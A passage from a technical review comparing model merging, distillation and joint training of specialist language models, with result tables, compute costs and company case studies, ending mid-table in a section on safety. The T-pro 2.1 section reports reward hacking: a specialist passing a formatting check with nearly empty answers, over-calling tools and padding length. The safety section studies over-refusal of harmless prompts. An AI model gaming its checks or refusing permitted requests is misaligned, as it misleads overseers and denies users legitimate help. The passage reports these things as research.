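Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved each weight by only about one step of bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which developers usually release models. If one of five specialists moves a weight by one step, a plain average moves it by a fifth of a step, and saving the result in bfloat16 rounds that back to zero. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.6 moves the weight by 0.6 of a step, which rounds up to a full step. This rounding could affect every merge of this kind, and it may account for some of the contrast between plain averaging and task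 arithmetic. Yang's team stores its merges in a 32-bit format to avoid the problem.

### Does distance from the starting checkpoint explain the disagreements?

Distance explains some of the disagreement between studies about merging, but less of it about distillation. The table compares how much of the specialists' gains were recovered in each study, from specialists trained with reinforcement learning alone to those that also had extensive supervised fine-tuning.

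| Study | Specialist training | Plain average | Task arithmetic | Plain MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | Reinforcement learning | 25% | 97% | 92% |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | Reinforcement learning | 16% | 99% | 95% |
| Wang, Long and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 47% | 100% | 111% |
| Gao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 33% | 72% | 36% |
| Liang and colleagues, public models | Fine-tuning for three, reinforcement learning for two | 26% | – | 71% |
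| Liang and colleagues, internal model | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 24% | 37% | 30% |

Plain averaging recovers between 16% and 47% regardless of how the specialists trained. The studies differ on task arithmetic. Adding the weight changes at a larger scale restored most of the lost skill for specialists that stayed close to their starting checkpoint, but little for Liang and colleagues' specialists, which suggests that those specialists' changes conflict. However, Liang and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5 without tuning it, and their task-arithmetic scores are suspiciously regular, so this result is weak evidence for a general rule.

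Their results by capability also suggest that averaging loses more skill when a specialist is further from the starting checkpoint. The two skills that averaging damaged, general reasoning and agentic tasks, had the lowest overlap between specialist and starting checkpoint, at 69% and 76%. In the experiment with public models, the finance specialist had the highest overlap, 84%, and averaging recovered 62% of its gain. The tool-use specialist had an overlap of 69%, and averaging recovered 8% of its gain. The relationship is loose, as the legal specialist also had an overlap of 69% but kept 41% of its gain. Overlap compares the models' outputs and may not track the distance between their weights.

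Plain MOPD fits the pattern poorly. It recovered only 36% of the gain made by Gao and colleagues' specialists, even though those specialists had trained by reinforcement learning alone. In both that experiment and Liang and colleagues' plain version, part of the shortfall came from dividing the loss unevenly between domains, not from distance.

The results differ most for offline distillation. Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovered about 97% for Xie and colleagues and 10.7% for Liang and colleagues. Distance and tuning are both possible reasons. Liang and colleagues gave every baseline the learning rate and number of updates that suited their own recipe, while Xie and colleagues found that offline methods need a much higher learning rate.

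Xie and colleagues also tested teachers that were further from the student, by distilling 8-billion-parameter specialists into a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the specialists' domains, offline fine-tuning recovered 93% of the gain in the mixed setting and 99% in the agentic one, compared with 77% and 73% for MOPD. But it lowered scores on other benchmarks by 9 and 15 points, while MOPD lowered them by 2 and 3. On-policy distillation thus has difficulty learning from distant teachers, as Liang and colleagues argue, but offline training can still learn from them if the developer accepts more forgetting.

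The studies also differ in model size, domains, number of specialists and room for improvement. Liang and colleagues' specialists gained 3.6 points on average, compared with 11.7 for the 8B specialists of Wu and colleagues, so an error of the same number of points changes the share of the gain recovered by more than three times as much. A cleaner test would save one set of specialists at several stages of training, then apply every method to each stage with separately tuned settings.

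### Costs

The next table gives training costs in GPU-hours. The teams used different chips, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Training all specialists | Joint reinforcement learning | MOPD, after the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | 5,220 | 3,042 | 741 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | 4,670 | 3,138 | 899 |
| Wang, Long and colleagues | 15,779 | 10,051 | 1,452 |

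A developer who has no specialists yet saves about a third or more of the computing time by using joint reinforcement learning. Once the specialists exist, merging takes by far the least computing time, and it also reduces the time needed for updates. In the 4B experiment of Wu and colleagues, training the instruction-following specialist took 412 GPU-hours. Retraining it and merging again would take little more than that, while retraining it and then distilling would take 1,153 GPU-hours and a new joint run would take 3,042.

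Distillation doesn't have to take much compute either. For an 8B model, Xie and colleagues used 18 to 26 GPU-hours to fine-tune on the specialists' answers and 383 to 416 for MOPD. The 18 to 26 GPU-hours exclude generating the answers, which a team can do once and reuse in many training runs. Liang and colleagues needed 550 GPU-hours for their main distillation stage and 35 for refinement.

Merging still takes compute to test the candidates. Yang and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours to build their merge and 2.5 to 3 to evaluate one model on AIME 2025. Testing 30 settings on that benchmark alone would take at least 75 GPU-hours, several times as much as building the merge.

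Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the specialists as separate modules, as in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. A simple version trains each specialist as an adapter, and Wu and colleagues found that such specialists scored within 1.4 points of fully trained ones on every benchmark. A server can hold all the adapters and send each request to the right one, so no domain's changes interfere with another's. But the developer has to store every module and choose the right one for each request, which is difficult when a task needs several skills.

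## Company reports of post-training in parallel teams

Company reports show that developers have merged specialists to build released models of up to 560 billion parameters. Few of the reports compare the merged model with a generalist trained on the same data, so they rarely show whether merging was the better choice. The technology company T-Tech did, and its merge beat ordinary joint reinforcement learning but roughly tied with a joint run that had a better starting point and a larger budget.

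### Two rounds of specialists in Command A

Cohere designed Command A for business tasks such as answering questions from company documents. Post-training alternated between work on a single model and work by separate teams:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.
2. Train six copies of it, one each for code, mathematics, retrieval (answering from documents the model looks up), multilingual tasks, safety, and general use with long documents.
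3. Average the six specialists.
4. Train six new specialists from that average, using preferences between pairs of answers or rewards that a program can check, depending on the domain.
5. Average those six.
6. Polish the result, which means training it on mixed data to improve its style and fix faults left by merging.

Let θ₀ be the shared instruction-tuned model, τᵢ the changes that the first round made to specialist i, and σᵢ the changes that the second round made to the average from step 3. With merge weights λᵢ and μᵢ, the model after step 5 is

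θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ τᵢ + Σ μᵢ σᵢ

The second merge doesn't shrink the first round's changes again, because all six new specialists contain the same average of them. The second round also lets each team try to restore skill that its domain lost in the first merge, though the second merge shrinks those repairs too.

Cohere chose this design largely for organisational reasons. Code and mathematics teams can generate huge amounts of synthetic data and check it automatically, while safety and retrieval teams rely more on human annotators. Separate training let each team choose its own data, settings and schedule. Cohere tracked about 500 metrics during development, which it believes would have been much less practical with one central team.

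### Searching for merge weights

Both merges were linear, and Cohere's developers chose the merge weights by hand. When a merged model did badly in a domain, they raised the weight of that domain's specialist, then tried small changes to the weights of the best merge so far. Raising a specialist's weight usually improved performance in its own domain. The harm to other domains was much harder to predict, probably because it depends on how all the specialists' changes overlap.

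The search also included leave-one-out merges, which average every specialist except one. If mathematics improves without the multilingual specialist, for example, that specialist has been harming mathematics. The team could then change how it trained the specialist instead of only lowering its weight. Much of the effort in merging went into such changes.

Evaluation limited the search, because building a merge took little computation but testing it on hundreds of metrics took a lot. Cohere also tried SLERP and task vectors and found no significant improvement over linear merging, but it gives no scores for either method.

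Large changes to the merge weights moved a domain's score by only 2–3%, and very few candidates failed badly at anything. This makes merging at 111 billion parameters look safer than in some experiments on smaller models. It also suggests that most of a domain's score didn't depend on changes unique to that domain's specialist, since a large cut in the specialist's weight should otherwise have lowered the score more. That part of the score probably came from the shared starting checkpoint or from changes that several specialists had in common.

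### Consistency between specialists

Cohere concluded that keeping the specialists consistent with one another mattered more than getting the highest score from each. It started them from a shared model partly because of the special tokens that mark tool calls. Only some specialists trained on these tokens, and merging the tokens' parameters from those specialists alone worked less well than first giving every specialist the same basic training on the tokens. Starting from a model that could already handle long documents also helped, because later training tended to weaken that ability and it was hard to restore.

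Each specialist's training data included a small amount from other domains. Even then, small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' versions of the shared data could cause one specialist to damage another.

The mathematics team found that its best-scoring models sometimes made the overall merge worse, so it test-merged candidates with instruction-tuned models and used the results to decide which ones to put forward. The code team averaged its reinforcement-learning model with the checkpoint it had started from, which undoes some of the specialist's weight change before the main merge.

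The equal-overlap formula shows why shared data can be worthwhile. When six specialists are merged with equal weights, each keeps 17% of its loss reduction if the overlap is zero, and 33% if the overlap is 0.2. If shared data produces an overlap of 0.2 but makes each specialist's own improvement 30% smaller, the merge keeps 0.7 × 33%, or 23%, of the original improvement, which is still more than 17%. Cohere doesn't report scores with and without the shared data, so the size of the real benefit is unknown.

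### Surviving skill in Command A

Linear merging lowered scores by an average of 1.8% compared with the specialists. Most metrics stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's score, and some improved. Merging preserved retrieval and general skills best and code worst.

These figures measure score retention, which is about 98%. Calculating gain recovery would require the starting checkpoint's scores, which Cohere doesn't give alongside them. If the starting checkpoint already scored 80% of what the specialists did, a retention of 98.2% would mean that the merge kept 91% of their gain. If it scored 95%, the merge would have kept 64%, and if it scored 98%, only 10%. The second round of specialists started from a merge that already combined all six domains, so its starting scores were probably high.

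The code results are more detailed, but they compare the code specialist with the finished Command A, so they include the effects of polishing as well as merging.

| Test | Code specialist | Command A | Score retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions in COBOL | 29.8 | 25.3 | 85% |
| Translating COBOL into Python | 64.6 | 55.7 | 86% |
| Spider (database queries) | 85.4 | 80.2 | 94% |
| HumanEval in six languages | 77.5 | 76.2 | 98% |
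| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | 87.0 | 86.2 | 99% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 24.9 | 26.9 | 108% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 23.4 | 26.8 | 115% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 8.9 | 14.7 | 165% |

The largest losses were in COBOL, an old business programming language with little relevance to the other specialists' domains. Command A beat its own code specialist at editing existing code, although Cohere hadn't set out to improve this skill. Editing requires following instructions and reading long files, so the other specialists may have contributed to the gain. An average over all the code tests would hide both the COBOL losses and the editing gain.

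### Repairing and polishing the merge

After merging, a few fine-tuning steps at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than in the main fine-tuning brought many metrics up to or above the specialists' scores. Cohere suggests that merging keeps the skills but leaves the model's internal representations slightly misaligned, and that a little training corrects this. That is plausible, but a few extra steps on good data might have improved the specialists too. Giving them the same steps would show how much of the merged model's improvement came from correcting the misalignment.

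In the polishing stage, the team generated four answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one that a reward model rated highest. It then alternated training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers with reinforcement learning on new answers, until human ratings stopped improving. The prompts covered reasoning, code and several languages, so this stage trained one model on mixed data.

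Human annotators compared Command A's answers with those of GPT-4o. The table gives the share of comparisons that Command A won, with ties counted as half:

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Earlier merge, before polishing | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 350 | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 150 | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 300 | 30.0% | 46.8% |

The improvement in code is too large to be chance, but the other two improvements are less certain. If the two sets of ratings were independent and had no ties, chance could produce differences of about 7 points for general prompts and 11 for reasoning. The real margins of error are probably smaller, because both versions answered prompts from the same collection.

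Much of the released model's appeal therefore comes from a stage of joint training. The merge may have damaged style and formatting, but a generalist without polishing might also have lost most comparisons with GPT-4o. Cohere's main results don't include a generalist trained on the pooled data, so they show that the approach is feasible but not that it is better.

### T-pro 2.1 and its jointly trained controls

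*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes T-pro 2.1, a 32-billion-parameter model that T-Tech built from Qwen3-32B for its own staff and services. The model handles 116 million requests a month, mostly in Russian, from more than 200 internal applications. The team wanted to improve general chat, instruction following and tool calling.

The team first compared fine-tuning a separate model for each domain with fine-tuning one model on everything. The single model scored within about a point of each specialist on instructions and tool calls, and beat the general specialist by 3.8 points on a test built from company requests. The team saw no reason to merge at this stage, so they started reinforcement learning from the single model. Command A's first round of specialists had no such comparison with a single model.

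In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each reward had a loophole that needed its own fix. The instruction specialist learned to pass an automated check of formatting rules with nearly empty answers. When asked to answer a question as an acrostic, it wrote only the initial letters. The team added a penalty for answers that passed the check but scored below a stronger model's answers on quality. The tool specialist learned to call a tool whenever it was unsure, so the team added examples in which no available tool was suitable. The general specialist learned to write longer and longer answers, which the team controlled with a length penalty and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. Without the stronger penalty, an 8-billion-parameter version also got worse in the other two domains and made the merged model worse, which supports Cohere's emphasis on consistency.

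Tsymboi and colleagues compared the merge with two forms of joint reinforcement learning. One trained the starting checkpoint on all three domains together. The other, a warm start, trained it on general chat first and then on instructions and tool calls together.

| Test | Start | Specialist | Merge | Joint | Joint, warm start | Merge's gain recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, Russian | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 51% |
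| Company requests | 66.0 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 75% |
| Instructions, Russian | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 30% |
| Tool calls, English | 68.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 72.1 | 101% |
| Tool calls, Russian | 58.2 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 65.3 | 91% |

The merge kept 98.5% of scores on average, very close to Command A's figure, but only 30% of the improvement in following instructions. Command A could have a similar loss that its average loss of 1.8% doesn't show.

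Ordinary joint training lowered the instruction score below the starting checkpoint's and recovered less than a third of the improvement in Russian tool calls. The warm start removed most of that disadvantage. It beat the merge on both chat tests, but trailed it by less than a point on tool calls and by 1.3 points on the instruction score.

The warm start used 1.7 times the training budget of the other joint runs. Merging required three specialists, which took 28, 40 and 62 hours to train on 32 GPUs, or about 4,200 GPU-hours in total. Without a GPU-hour figure for the joint runs, the results don't show which approach is more efficient.

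### Joint training at a smaller scale

Before these runs, Tsymboi and colleagues tried more versions of joint training on an 8-billion-parameter model. The ratios give the shares of tool and instruction data.

| Training | Instructions, Russian | Tool calls, Russian | Tool calls, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From the fine-tuned checkpoint* | | | |
| No further training | 73.1 | 53.1 | 61.2 |
| Tools and instructions | 80.1 | 49.0 | 54.5 |
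| All three domains, mixed in each batch | 68.7 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| All three domains, one per batch | 73.7 | 54.2 | 62.1 |
| *After reinforcement learning on general chat* | | | |
| No further training | 72.7 | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| Tools and instructions, 80:20 | 78.0 | 53.9 | 63.7 |
| Tools and instructions, 65:35 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 63.8 |
| Tools and instructions, 50:50 | 77.9 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Tools and instructions, 71:29, larger budget | 78.0 | 56.2 | 66.0 |

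Putting one domain in each batch raised the instruction score by five points and left tool calls almost unchanged. Hauzenberger and colleagues' comparison lacked this control. The result supports the idea that mixing domains within an update can hurt, even when the domains and rewards stay the same. But it comes from only one pair of runs, which used reinforcement learning instead of distillation. The gain also did little more than return the instruction score to its starting level.

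The team argue that joint training makes balancing the domains a fragile search over settings. Their results support this for the first starting checkpoint but not for the second. After general training, every mixing ratio improved both skills, and raising the share of instruction data from 20% to 50% changed the instruction score by at most 2.1 points and the tool-call score by at most 1.2. The starting checkpoint made more difference than the mixing ratio.

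### SLERP and near-linear merging

T-Tech merged the instruction and tool specialists first, then merged the result with the general specialist. Both steps used SLERP. For two sets of weights a and b with an angle Ω between them, SLERP gives

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] b

where t sets the position along the arc. When the angle is small, the two coefficients are almost exactly 1 − t and t, which makes the result a linear merge. At an angle of one degree and t = 0.5, each coefficient is about 0.50002. Specialists that share a starting checkpoint and have had only a short period of reinforcement learning should be very close together, so T-pro 2.1 is probably a linear merge in all but name.

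Merging the general specialist last gave an average of 69.0 on company requests, compared with 65.1 and 66.0 for the other two merging orders. Tsymboi and colleagues attribute this to SLERP giving different results in different orders. But they used the same coefficients for every order, so changing the order also changed how much weight each specialist received. That change in weights is the more likely cause.

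They also merged all three specialists in one step with a spherical method and with TIES. Even with tuned settings, the spherical merge scored 64.4 on company requests and the TIES merge scored 63.8, both below the starting checkpoint's 66.0. The two-step merge scored 69.6. It had separate coefficients for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, which may explain its lead. The comparison didn't include a plain average.

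A short round of fine-tuning after the merge slightly lowered the scores for following instructions and calling tools, so the team dropped it. Extra training after a merge therefore doesn't always restore lost skills. This is consistent with Cohere's results, because Command A's polishing was much longer and included preference training and reinforcement learning.

### Short specialist branches in MobileLLM-Pro

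Meta used merging near the end of pre-training for a one-billion-parameter model meant to run on phones. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting one checkpoint into four branches, training each on a different group of data, and averaging them with unequal weights. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, supplied target probabilities throughout, so the branches were distilled specialists with a common teacher.

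Each branch trained for only 500 updates on 60 million tokens, while the learning rate fell from an already low value to zero. Huber and colleagues found that the method works only if the model's weights have already settled and the branches make small changes to them. Both conditions fit the theory that specialists merge well while they remain in the same loss basin.

| Model | Average of ten tests | TriviaQA (factual questions) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) |
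|---|---|---|---|
| Before branching | 53.6 | 36.6 | 71.3 |
| Branch 1 | 54.8 | 36.8 | 76.5 |
| Branch 2 | 56.2 | 40.1 | 76.9 |
| Branch 3 | 54.1 | 37.5 | 73.6 |
| Branch 4 | 56.4 | 39.9 | 78.5 |
| Merge | 56.7 | 40.2 | 76.8 |

The merge beat all four branches on every one of the ten tests except BoolQ, but its average was only 0.3 points above the best branch's. The branches were also not the usual narrow specialists. Branches 2 and 4 improved on almost everything, which suggests that their changes overlapped heavily. If so, averaging could keep the shared improvement and cancel some of the noise.

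Huber and colleagues attribute the result to beneficial relationships between the specialists. They don't report a single branch trained on the mixed data for this stage. Such a branch might have improved just as much, since lowering the learning rate at the end of pre-training often helps by itself. The results are good evidence that merging short branches is safe, but they provide little evidence about combining fully trained specialists in mathematics and code.

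### Pipelines that fuse, distil or train jointly

The Chinese company Meituan also combined separately trained specialists, at a much larger scale, in its 560-billion-parameter model LongCat-Flash-Thinking. According to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), the team trained specialists in science and mathematics, code, and agentic tasks, merged their parameters into one model, and then gave that model general reinforcement learning. The released model, like Command A, therefore had joint training after the merge.

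The specialists needed different kinds of feedback. A reasoning model compared science and mathematics answers with reference solutions, while code ran in a test environment. For creative writing and other tasks without a checkable answer, a separate reward model scored the response. Training the domains separately avoids balancing these kinds of feedback in one run.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on the successor model, gives a reason to keep training varied within a domain. The team expected general skill with tools to come from practice with many different tools and ways of using them, so they built environments covering more than 20 subject areas, each with at least 20 tools. If they were right, splitting agentic training among ever narrower specialists would remove some of the variety that makes the skill general.

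Other developers train specialists separately but combine them by distillation. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training specialists in software engineering, building web interfaces, working in a terminal and general tasks, then combining them into one coding model by on-policy distillation. The developers conclude that the student keeps specialist-level performance in all these areas, though it still trails the strongest models on some agent tests. They list more efficient ways of combining specialists as future work.

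Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Solar Open 2 also use on-policy distillation, while DeepSeek-V3.2 uses offline distillation. Like Command A's pipeline, these have the organisational advantage of letting teams develop specialists in parallel.

Some companies train all the domains together. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that the education company PhysicsWallah trained for Indian entrance examinations. The team used one reinforcement-learning pipeline, running on two GPUs, for physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning. When the base model proved weak at chemistry, they increased the share of chemistry questions. The four subjects use similar answer formats and the same reward, so the team had less reason to separate them than Cohere had with code and safety.

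Rastogi and colleagues also merged checkpoints, but only successive ones from the same run, to make training more stable. Cohere similarly averaged two or three code models trained with different random seeds. Neither practice combines different skills, so a company that reports using "model merging" may not be merging domain specialists.

### Evidence from a company's choice of method

A released model shows that its training method worked well enough for the company's purposes, but not how close the alternatives came. Companies usually describe the method they kept, and they may have abandoned others because of cost, deadlines or a programming error rather than poor results.

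Cohere, a typical case, values merging because it lets teams work independently and lets the company adjust the balance between skills without retraining. Those benefits could justify merging even if a generalist would have scored a point or two higher. Comparisons with GPT-4o or Llama don't help to show whether a generalist would have done so, because those models also differ in pre-training, data and size, not only in how their developers combined skills.

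T-Tech's report is more informative because it includes approaches that failed. Joint training failed from one starting checkpoint but nearly matched the merge from another. If the report had included only the first result, the case for merging would have looked much stronger.

Searching through many merges can also inflate the score of the one the developer keeps. In T-Tech's tests, scores on company requests varied with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points when the merge used specialist checkpoints saved at slightly different times. With that much variation, the best of 20 equally good merges would score about 1.4 points above the average by luck, which is more than the 0.9-point difference between the merge and the warm-start joint model on this test. Choosing a merge on one set of questions and reporting its score on another reduces the problem, and T-Tech used separate validation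 data for at least part of its search.

The number of companies using a method is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they read one another's reports. Tsymboi and colleagues call merging a standard step in large post-training systems, citing Command A. In their own work at T-Tech, however, separate specialists brought no benefit during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which Command A's developers trained and merged their first six specialists.

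## Whether safety training survives merging

One of the specialists in a merge can be a safety model, trained to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. In the few experiments that measure refusal properly, it survives averaging about as well as other skills do at the same merge weight. Most evaluations can't show how well refusal survives, because they omit the starting checkpoint's scores or don't test whether the merged model still answers harmless requests.

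### How an average hides a loss

MergeBench reports its results as averages across five domains, with no separate figure for safety. A merge that keeps all of the specialists' scores in four domains but only 60% in safety would still retain 92% on average.

An average over safety tests can mislead too. Three of MergeBench's four tests, WildGuardTest, HarmBench and DoAnythingNow, give a model a higher score the more often it refuses. The fourth, XSTest, mixes 200 harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would score 100% on the first three tests and 44% on XSTest, for an average of 86%. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) avoids this problem by testing MergeBench's specialists on XSTest alone.

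Models can also err by refusing harmless requests. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, merged five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each trained on a different kind of preference data. The original model handled 91.2% of harmful requests safely but answered only 27.0% of harmless ones that looked suspicious. A merge made with DELLA-TIES, a method related to DARE, handled 88.0% of the harmful requests safely and answered 70.0% of the harmless ones. The average of the two scores rose from 59 to 79, but the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose by more than a third, from 8.8% to 12.0%.

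### MergeBench's specialists

*CoMerge* (2026) gives score retention by domain for merges of MergeBench's five specialists:

| Starting checkpoint and method | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, plain average | 97% | 92% | 101% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, task arithmetic | 97% | 87% | 104% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, TIES | 97% | 93% | 101% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Localize-and-Stitch | 98% | 95% | 97% |
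| Gemma 2 2B Instruct, plain average | 90% | 82% | 94% |

Merging preserved a larger share of the safety score than of the mathematics score in every row, but usually a smaller share than of the code score. Safety retention also depended little on the merging method, varying by 1.4 points across nine ways of merging the Llama specialists, compared with 8 points for mathematics. But instruction tuning had already taught both starting checkpoints to refuse harmful requests, so gain recovery could be much lower than retention.

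*Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) gives separate scores on the same four tests, including for merges that began from a model with no such training. These are the scores before the paper's own correction step:

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B, linear | Llama 3.2 3B, task arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, linear | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
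| WildGuardTest | 48.9 | 48.3 | 82.4 | 77.3 |
| HarmBench | 38.8 | 39.4 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| DoAnythingNow | 31.7 | 22.0 | 74.3 | 55.0 |
| XSTest | 49.3 | 57.1 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| Average | 42.2 | 41.7 | 80.3 | 74.4 |

The linear merge from the pre-trained model refused fewer than half of the prompts on each refusal test. Its XSTest score is about what a model would get by answering everything or refusing everything. The merge from the instruction-tuned model did far better, though that model is also larger. Its average of 80.3 is still lower than the 86 a model would get by refusing everything. The merge is the better model, but it outscores blanket refusal only on XSTest. Replacing linear merging with task arithmetic lowered its score by 19 points on DoAnythingNow, a set of prompts written to get a model to ignore its rules, and by almost nothing on HarmBench or XSTest.

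### Refusals and training length

Kozodoi and colleagues measured safety only by the share of HarmBench prompts that a merged model refused. Each cell gives the refusal rate when the specialists were trained to their optimum, then the best rate at any training length.

| Method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.0; 8.5 (2×) | 12.5; 12.5 (1×) | 25.5; 25.5 (1×) |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0; 10.0 (2×) | 30.0; 30.5 (3×) | 42.0; 50.0 (3×) |
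| TIES | 20.0; 24.0 (1.5×) | 36.0; 36.0 (1×) | 53.5; 68.5 (3×) |
| DARE with TIES | 19.0; 23.5 (1.5×) | 37.5; 45.5 (5×) | 53.5; 61.5 (5×) |
| Greedy soup | 6.0; 9.0 (2×) | 12.5; 12.5 (1×) | 23.0; 23.0 (1×) |

Plain averaging did badly at every training length, and its refusal rate was between 3% and 6% when the specialists were trained for five times the optimal length. Kozodoi and colleagues report that TIES and DARE with TIES work best with overtrained specialists here too. That holds at 4B, but at 2B the TIES merge's refusal rate was highest at the optimal length and fell to 16.5% at three times that length. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used 200 prompts. The margin of error would then be up to 7 points, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

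The study gives no refusal rate for the safety specialist or the starting checkpoint, so score retention and gain recovery cannot be calculated. The missing rates also make it harder to explain why TIES did well. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a localised change that TIES preserves, but the TIES merge may instead have stayed closer to a starting checkpoint that already refused some requests. At 0.8B, with specialists trained to their optimum, the TIES merge matched the starting checkpoint's instruction-following score of 33.6, while the plain average dropped to 18.5.

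Kozodoi and colleagues note that greedy soup may leave out the safety specialist, because it chooses specialists by an accuracy score that doesn't count refusals of harmful requests.

### Refusal measured from the starting checkpoint

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, report everything needed to calculate gain recovery, including answers to harmless prompts. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, to refuse harmful prompts and another to rate how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale. They then merged the two specialists with equal weights.

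| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts | Rates harm correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Refusal specialist | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Rating specialist | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.6% |

The linear merge recovered 88% of the gain in refusals but only 62% of the refusal specialist's excess caution. TIES recovered 90% of the gain, so it would have ranked first on a test of refusals alone, but it also took on nearly all of the excess caution.

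Harm rating almost disappeared. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as much data as the rating specialist and that its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer. Larger changes dominate an equal average, but size can't be the whole cause, because when they retrained the refusal specialist on the same amount of data as the rating specialist, the linear merge still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and its recovery of the refusal gain fell to 62%. Guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so the merged models probably often refused or replied in prose instead of giving a rating, and they may have kept more ability to recognise harm than the score reflects.

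Yang, Jin and colleagues merged five Mistral 7B models. Harmlessness training raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 78.1% to 85.4%. The plain average of all five models reached 81.5%, recovering 47% of that gain, and task arithmetic reached 83.9%, recovering 79%. The model trained for honesty had also improved by almost six points on this test, which helped the merges.

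The simplest quadratic formula predicts a recovery of 75% for two specialists and 36% for five. Linear merging gave similar results for refusal, at 88% and 62% with two specialists and 47% with five, and many results for other skills are also near the predictions. These results don't suggest that refusal is unusually fragile or durable, though they come from only two small models. Neither experiment included a mathematics or code specialist, so neither can directly rank refusal against those skills. *CoMerge* compares the domains directly, but only by score retention.

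### Adding safety to a domain specialist

Training in a field such as medicine often weakens a model's refusals. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose a repair called MergeAlign. It takes a base model θ, a domain specialist and the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the base, then computes

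θ_merged = θ + τ_domain + τ_alignment

Here τ_domain is the task vector of the domain specialist, and τ_alignment is that of the instruction-tuned model. The method is task arithmetic with λ = 1, though Thakkar and colleagues describe it as interpolation.

They applied it to medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they trained the medical model directly on preference data with a method called ORPO. The safety score is the share of safe answers to 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails collection, as judged by another model.

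| Medical model | Medical tests | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, training an adapter | 59.75 | 81.46% |
| The same, with a different safety dataset | 60.29 | 86.13% |
| ORPO, training all parameters | 58.58 | 89.55% |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 99.67% |

In both fields, the merged model was about as safe as the instruction-tuned Llama and lost little domain skill. But Thakkar and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, and a medical model that refused many legitimate questions about drugs or poisons could score 99.67% too. The alignment vector also contains all of Meta's instruction tuning, so the comparison with ORPO is between Meta's full post-training and one short training run on public data.

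SLERP scored about 10% lower on safety than MergeAlign. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that SLERP causes interference by interpolating all the parameters instead of only the changes, but that makes no difference when the models share a base. A simpler explanation is that SLERP shrinks each set of changes to roughly half its size, while MergeAlign keeps both at full size.

Full-size addition doesn't always work. With specialists based on Qwen2.5, MergeAlign made the code model safer with little loss of performance, but it made the mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics.

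Averaging can remove safety behaviour just by shrinking the weight changes that produced it, even with no second specialist to interfere. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes averaging each of two instruction-tuned models with its own base model. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell as the base model's share grew and levelled off near the base model's own score. In *BYOL* (2026), by contrast, merges of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with specialists in Chichewa and Māori closely matched Gemma's original bias and toxicity scores, even though Gemma's weight in the Chichewa merge was only 0.4. Those tests were in English, so they don't show how the merged models behave in the added languages.

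### Merging compared with mixing in safety data

A few months before Command A, Cohere's research group published an early comparison in a paper also titled *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024). They trained an eight-billion-parameter model in six languages. They merged a safety specialist with a general one and compared the result with a single model trained on 15% safety data. The table shows how much each model reduced harmful answers relative to the starting checkpoint, then how often GPT-4 preferred its answers on ordinary prompts.

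| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| General specialist, no safety data | 41.4%; 70.0% | 39.2%; 70.7% |
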